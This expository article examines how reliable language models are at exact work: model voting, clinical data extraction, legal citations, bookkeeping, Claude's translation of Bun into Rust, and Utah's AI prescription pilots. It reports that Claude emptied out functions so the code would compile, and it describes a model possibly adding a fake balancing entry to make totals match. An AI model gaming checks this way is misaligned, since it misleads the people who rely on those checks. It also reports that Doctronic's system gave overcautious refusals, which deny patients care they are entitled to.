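*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) points out a stricter limit. Voting can't produce an answer that no model gave, so its accuracy can't exceed the share of questions that at least one model gets right. All 67 models in Chen's test failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, which limits any vote among them to 94.8% accuracy.

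The limit seems to be lower when models have to write their own answers, as they do in most office work. On each of 79 science questions, at least one model picked the right option from a list. When Chen removed the options, there were ten questions that no model answered correctly.

Adding a weak model to a panel can also make it worse. Chen tried all 455 panels of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, a panel's vote scored two percentage points below its best member on an easier set of questions and ten points below on a harder one. But when the models were about equally good, votes from three different models beat three votes from the best one by an average of 2.7 points.

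Choosing models that tend to fail on different questions helps a little more. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared panels chosen this way with equally capable panels. The diverse panels gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, but the largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions.

Using models from different families is a cruder way to get variety. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a true-or-false verdict from a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models' probes labeled true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly.

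This is less surprising when one works out the numbers. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance that both accept the same one is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models each accept 10% of false claims, both would accept the same false claim 1% of the time if their errors were independent, 3.3% with a correlation of 0.26, and 4.2% with a correlation of 0.36. Halving both models' error rates would help more than lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26.

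### Why not just write a program?

MAKER's prompt already contains the whole strategy for solving the Tower of Hanoi, and a dozen lines of code could carry it out almost instantly at almost no cost. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they deliberately left out tools because they were studying how reliably models carry out instructions. The puzzle suited them because the right answer is known at every step, which let them measure error rates and plan the run.

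That is a good defence of the experiment but a weaker argument for using the method. The puzzle is easy to measure because every step has been worked out in advance and has one exact answer, which is also why a program can solve it. Voting is more useful when a step requires reading but the answer is short enough to compare. The clerk's receipts fit this description, but her letters don't, because two good letters will almost never match word for word. The software would need another model to decide which letters count as the same vote.

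A model can sometimes work out the steps itself. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini propose ways to break up a multiplication and vote on the proposals. With enough votes, the system got every five-digit multiplication in the test right and about 95% of the six-digit ones.

There is little evidence yet from real work. In *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), Cognizant, whose lab built MAKER with the University of Texas at Austin, mentions hospitals, factories and government systems only as possible uses.

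The closest thing to a test of office work is a small pilot on value added tax (VAT). In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) had agents work out the tax on 40 invented cross-border sales. The job had five parts, including classifying the goods, finding the right country's rules and deciding whether the supplier or the customer had to account for the tax. Santos varied only the number of agents that shared these parts.

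One worker doing everything got 72% of the cases right, five specialists got 77%, and the two arrangements in between each got 83%. The single worker most often went wrong in choosing the country, while the five specialists most often went wrong in combining the parts into a final decision. With only 40 cases, the middle arrangements could have beaten the five specialists by chance.

Santos also introduced faults. The agents handled timeouts and broken tools well, but a single false record in the correct format lowered accuracy in every arrangement, most of all where the work was most finely divided. MAKER's rule of discarding malformed replies wouldn't catch such a record.

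The clerk can at least use split votes to decide which receipts to read herself, such as one the model puts under "travel" three times and "entertainment" twice. Voting doesn't reveal a mistake the model makes every time, but asking the opposite question sometimes does. Gorbett and colleagues had models judge pairs of statements of which exactly one was true, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and this can be checked without knowing which is true. Depending on the dataset, this caught between 30% and 78% of the false statements that two models both accepted in their written answers. In the other cases, at least one of the models had also rejected the true statement, so its answers were consistent but wrong.

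## Precise work in medicine, law, accounting and software

Hospitals, law firms and software companies already use models for work where one wrong value matters, and some have counted the models' mistakes. The medical studies are detailed, but they take so long to publish that the models they test are usually a year or two out of date.

### Reading values out of patient records

Doctors record most of what they learn about a patient in ordinary prose. Researchers studying a disease need those facts in a table, so someone has to read the notes and fill in the columns, a job called chart review. As with the clerk's invoices, each cell has one right value, which is somewhere in the text.

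In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models at a Stanford clinic for diseases that scar or inflame the lungs. Each model read the latest note for each of 100 patients and answered ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether a breathing problem had put the patient in hospital. The researchers repeated the whole test ten times. Three specialists answered the same questions separately, then met to agree on the right answers.

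The specialists' individual answers were right 96.2% of the time. Seven of the 12 models did about as well, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. The other five did significantly worse, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ran with its reasoning turned off. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

If anything, the comparison favours the specialists, since they also wrote the answer key. But at 96.2% accuracy per question, only about 68% of patients would have all ten answers right if errors were independent ($0.962^{10}$).

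Much of the models' accuracy came from the prompts. Short questions worked badly, so a specialist added rules. For example, a visit to the emergency room doesn't count as a hospital stay, and a patient who takes nintedanib, a drug for scarred lungs, counts as having the disease. The specialist revised the prompts until all the answers for ten patients were correct, which took three to five rounds. The researchers then froze the prompts and tested them on the 100 other patients, which was a much better test of accuracy than the perfect score on the first ten.

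Choosing among several categories was harder. When two of the models had to name the type of lung disease, gpt-oss-120b was right 91.1% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 88.0%. Assigning diagnosis codes for a hospital bill is the same kind of choice, but the American code book has more than 70,000 entries, many of which differ only in a detail such as left or right. A good score on yes-or-no questions is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will assign these codes.

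Numbers can be harder to extract than descriptions. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* covers three models from 2024 that extracted data from 36 medical research papers. They extracted 82% to 92% of the background details correctly, but ChatGPT-4o extracted only 64% of the study results correctly. Asking the models to reason step by step or check their own work changed the scores for background details by only a few points.

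### A person and a model together

The Stanford models each had one note to read. At Mount Sinai in New York, patients with inflammatory bowel disease had a median of 279 notes, and a fact such as a relative's cancer might appear in only one of them. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts such facts using MedGemma 3, an open model that Google adapted for medicine. The model reads the notes in chunks and returns each value with a quotation from its source note. A reviewer can open that note with one click, see the highlighted passage and correct the value.

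Two residents, a fellow and a medical student each extracted values from ten patients' notes by hand and ten with the system. By hand, they got 68% of the values right and took a median of 9.4 minutes per patient. With the system, they got 89% right and took 3.6 minutes. The biggest gains were on facts scattered over many notes.

MedGemma alone averaged 69.3% on a somewhat different set of 12 variables. That average is misleading, because the model got about 92% right on nine of them and scored zero on the other three, never extracting a value for any of the three. Those included disease location and family history of cancer. A reviewer can learn to look for a gap like that, but if the errors were spread evenly, the reviewer would have to check all 12 variables. The model supplied a value where the record had none in 1.2% of cases.

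### When the answer key is wrong

People's error rates are an obvious benchmark for a model, but they are hard to measure because people usually write the answer key too. In the Mount Sinai study, independent reviewers agreed with each other only 70% of the time. Where they agreed, the answer key matched them 81% of the time. Some of the errors counted against both the people and the model were therefore probably mistakes in the key.

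*Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* tested a model that filled in research forms from doctors' notes on cancer patients who had radiation treatment. The model matched 83.8% of the values that staff had entered during routine work, and in 8.6% of cases it gave a different specific value. But a later review found that about 7.5% of the staff's entries were wrong. A hospital that scored the model against its existing database would therefore count some correct answers as errors.

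A model and a person with the same error rate can pose different risks. Three clerks who each misread 4% of invoices will mostly misread different ones, and each clerk's mistakes will affect only that clerk's share of the work. A model that misinterprets credit notes will get every one wrong in every office that uses it. That can be much worse, though it is also easier to fix once somebody notices.

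### Small models and specialised models

An office that needs only one kind of output, such as an expense category for each receipt, can train a small classifier instead of using a general model. The training data would be a few thousand receipts that people have already sorted. The classifier can only output a probability for each category on the list, so it can't invent a category or add an explanation. It is cheap to run and stays the same until somebody retrains it. But it needs those labelled receipts, and somebody has to label new examples when the office adds a category, whereas with a general model they can just edit the prompt.

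Extracting the simplest values may not even require a classifier. Neuse and colleagues cite earlier work in which fixed text patterns, which need no training, were about as accurate as language models at extracting simple facts.

Among general models, size alone is a poor predictor of accuracy. In the Stanford study, gpt-oss-20b did about as well on yes-or-no questions as gpt-oss-120b, which is six times as large. It scored lower on disease types, but not significantly. At Mount Sinai, MedGemma 3 scored ten points higher than Llama 3.3, a general model more than twice its size. MedGemma's medical training may explain the gap, but the models come from different companies, so other differences could explain it.

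Very small models can do well on one measure of accuracy and badly on another. Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, had open models look for medical conditions in the records of 10,659 hospital patients in Calgary. The smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, found 97% of the conditions, but only 40% of the conditions it reported were real. If those rates held for diabetes, the model would find 97 of 100 diabetic patients and wrongly flag about 145 other people. That might be acceptable for a first pass before a person reads the flagged records, but not for a table that nobody checks.

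Model fees are often small compared with the cost of human review. At Stanford, asking a model one question about one note cost between less than a tenth of a cent and 11 cents, so ten questions would cost at most $1.10. If a reviewer who earns $60 an hour spends 3.6 minutes on each patient, the review costs $3.60 per patient.

Stability is a better reason to prefer a model that runs on the office's own machines. Chen and colleagues could record the exact version of the two gpt-oss models, and anyone could still run the same files in five years. The researchers reached most of OpenAI's other models through the hospital's gateway, which didn't report which version had answered.

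### Citations that look right

In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes.

Invented cases are the easiest citation errors to catch, because a database search can show whether a case exists. A program can also check whether the quoted words appear in the decision. But a real, accurately quoted case may not support the argument, or a later court may have overruled it, and finding these problems usually takes a lawyer.

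Tools that search a legal database before answering invent cases less often, but they can still misread the cases they find. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 questions. Depending on the tool, 17% to 33% of the answers contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the tool's claim. Those tools ran on models that are now several generations old, and current ones are probably better.

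Lawyers need a very low error rate per citation because a brief contains many citations and a court may punish a lawyer for a single fake one. If each citation independently has a 95% chance of being correct, a brief with 20 citations has only a 36% chance of having no citation errors. At 99.9% per citation, that chance rises to 98%.

### Books that balance and are still wrong

Accountants built error checks into their work long before computers. In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction goes into two accounts, as a debit in one and a credit in the other, so total debits must equal total credits. The bookkeeper also compares the ledger with the bank statement. Suppose a customer pays £4,817.50 and a model records the payment wrongly:

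| Mistake | Do debits and credits differ? | Does the bank statement differ? |
|---|---|---|
| £4,871.50 in the customer's account only | Yes | No |
| £4,871.50 in both accounts | No | Yes |
| The right amount, but another customer's account | No | No |

Nobody catches the last mistake until the customer who paid gets a reminder.

Agents in the small trial on value added tax sometimes got the tax wrong because they chose the wrong country's rules. This kind of mistake would not stop the books from balancing.

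A check can also backfire if the model has to satisfy it. The quickest way to make two totals match is to add an entry for the difference. A bookkeeper would know that this defeats the purpose of the check, but a model told only to make the totals match might do it.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

Claude did something very similar during one of the largest pieces of exact work anyone has given a model. Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all of it from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), published in July, describes the work at length. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

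The original had 535,496 lines. Sumner was the only engineer on the job, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. The translation took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

He first spent three hours with Claude on a guide to translating each common pattern, then tried the guide on three of the 1,448 files. One copy of Claude then translated each file, and two others reviewed the result. None of the code worked at first.

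The first list of repairs came from the compiler, which turns a program into instructions that a processor can run and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. Rust's rules are unusually strict about memory. Many of Bun's old bugs came from releasing memory twice or using it after its release, and Rust's compiler rejects most code that could do either. It found about 16,000 errors, which Sumner divided among the 64 copies of Claude.

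When Sumner told Claude to get the code to compile, it emptied out functions that had errors, which let them compile. He fixed this by changing the reviewers' instructions. He did the same throughout, correcting the process that produced bad code instead of the code itself.

The test suite could catch errors that the compiler couldn't. Bun already had more than 60,000 tests, which made about 1.4 million checks on one of the systems Sumner used. The tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on both the old and new versions. Within two days of the first full run, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version only when every test passed on all six platforms, and he made sure none had been skipped.

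The reviewing copies of Claude saw only the changed code, without the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case they found that a program would release some memory while another part of the program still needed it, and then release it again. Rust's compiler didn't catch this because the other part was an older library that its rules don't cover. Copies of the same model miss many of the same mistakes, but a fresh copy isn't influenced by the reasoning that led to them.

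### What the tests missed

Even with all these checks, the translation introduced 19 known bugs, which Sumner's team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

In one case, the original Zig code carried out a step inside the check that the step had gone as expected. Zig always runs such a check, but Claude's Rust version runs only in the builds developers use for testing, because the compiler removes it from the builds that go to users. The step therefore ran in testing but was silently skipped for users.

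In another, Claude set a temporary limit on the number of stored file names, with a comment that a later stage would supply the real limit. No later stage did, so the limit fell from 8.4 million names to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. In a third, the program crashed when it read a text with an odd number of bytes, whereas the old version had ignored the last byte.

Nineteen regressions in 535,496 lines is a very low rate, about one for every 28,000 lines. The count is a minimum because it covers only regressions found by early July. The new version was already in wide use by then, as Anthropic had shipped it in June inside Claude Code, its programming tool. The independent developer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy. Sumner's team has since tested the parts of Bun that read files by running them 100 billion times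 on automatically generated input, which led to about 15 more fixes.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, also moved part of the command-line version of Copilot, its AI coding assistant, to Rust in 2026. GitHub (2026) reported in August that the program is now significantly faster, though its user interface is still in TypeScript.

Models are unusually well suited to translating programs. The old program specifies exactly what the new one should do, a compiler rejects many kinds of mistakes within minutes, and in Bun's case thousands of tests already existed. An office that wants a model to run its payroll can check the results against last year's payslips, but it rarely has 60,000 tests.

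### How reliable is reliable enough

Whether a given error rate is acceptable depends on what a mistake costs and whether somebody will notice it in time. Suppose a model gets an item wrong with probability $q$, people catch a share $d$ of the mistakes before they do any harm, and each of the others costs $C$. The average loss per item is $q(1-d)C$. If the office can accept an average loss of $B$ per item, it needs

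$$q\le\frac{B}{(1-d)\,C}.$$

With invented costs and an acceptable loss of 10p per item, the limits vary enormously:

| Job | Cost of an uncaught mistake | Mistakes caught | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice letter, read before posting | £50 | 90% | 1 in 50 |
| Invoice letter, posted unread | £50 | None | 1 in 500 |
| Bank transfer, sent unread | £5,000 | None | 1 in 50,000 |

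A model that is 98% accurate is good enough for the first job but far too unreliable for the third. The share of mistakes caught is the least certain of these numbers, because people check less carefully when a system is nearly always right. Average loss is also the wrong measure when a mistake could kill someone.

The same formula applies to human error. If the clerk gets one letter in 100 wrong, a model with the same error rate and the same checks does no more harm than she does. Holding the model to one error in 50,000 while accepting one in 100 from her would be odd, unless its mistakes are harder to catch or come in larger batches.

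### Utah's acne pilot

Since October 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health has been able to prescribe acne treatments to adults in Utah. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles with a phone. The system then chooses from a short list of preapproved treatments, all applied to the skin (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The pilot excludes severe acne and drugs taken by mouth, so the system can't prescribe isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects.

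The short list of permitted treatments makes mistakes less harmful but doesn't make the system more accurate. Like a strict output format, it rules out some errors, such as prescribing a dangerous drug, but not others. The system could still mistake another skin condition for acne and prescribe a permitted treatment that does nothing.

The other safeguard is review by physicians, which the company relaxes in three stages. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's description:

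| Stage | Patients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

ASCO AI in Oncology gives different intervals, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. To move up a stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

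These are sensible targets, but the samples are small. If physicians agreed with only 92% of the system's prescriptions in the long run, it would still have about an 18% chance of winning agreement on at least 95 of the first 100. By the rule of three, 500 patients without a serious adverse event would still be compatible with a true event rate as high as about 0.6%.

Agreement with doctors can also be lower in a pilot than in a company's earlier data. In an earlier Utah pilot, a system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Before the pilot began, the company's data showed agreement with doctors in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). In the first five months, the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside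 Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Nolla reports agreement of more than 96% for its own system, and that figure may also fall in its own pilot.

When a physician questioned one of Doctronic's renewals, a second physician reviewed it. At least one physician approved the renewal in 97% of cases, which would meet a 95% target that the system would miss by the first count. The higher figure partly reflects real disagreement between doctors, but because only disputed renewals got a second opinion, the second review could raise the score and never lower it. A fairer test would also send some approved renewals to a second physician, and compare how often the system agrees with a doctor to how often two doctors agree with each other.

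Doctronic's system also made mistakes by refusing renewals. It declined to renew in 28% of cases, and physicians judged 31% of its clinical refusals too cautious. These mistakes do little harm, since the patient can have a free video consultation with a doctor instead. The company says it can tune the system to approve more, which would mean fewer wrong refusals but more wrong approvals, which are more harmful.

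About three months into the pilot, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. A clinician still had to authorise every request, so this was evidence about the system and the clinicians together. The state medical board called for the pilot's suspension in April, complaining that it had learned of the project only after the launch.

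The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's 12-month *Agreement* (2026) for Nolla's pilot also bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm that its system causes. The state can waive only its own rules, and Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that it is an open question whether federal law lets an AI tool prescribe at all.

The third stage will be the hardest to judge. If the system writes 1,000 prescriptions and ten are wrong, a 10% sample will contain one of the ten on average, and has about a 35% chance of containing none ($0.9^{10}$). A bad reaction should still be noticed, because a physician reviews every reported side effect, but a patient whose cream doesn't work may stop using it without reporting the problem.
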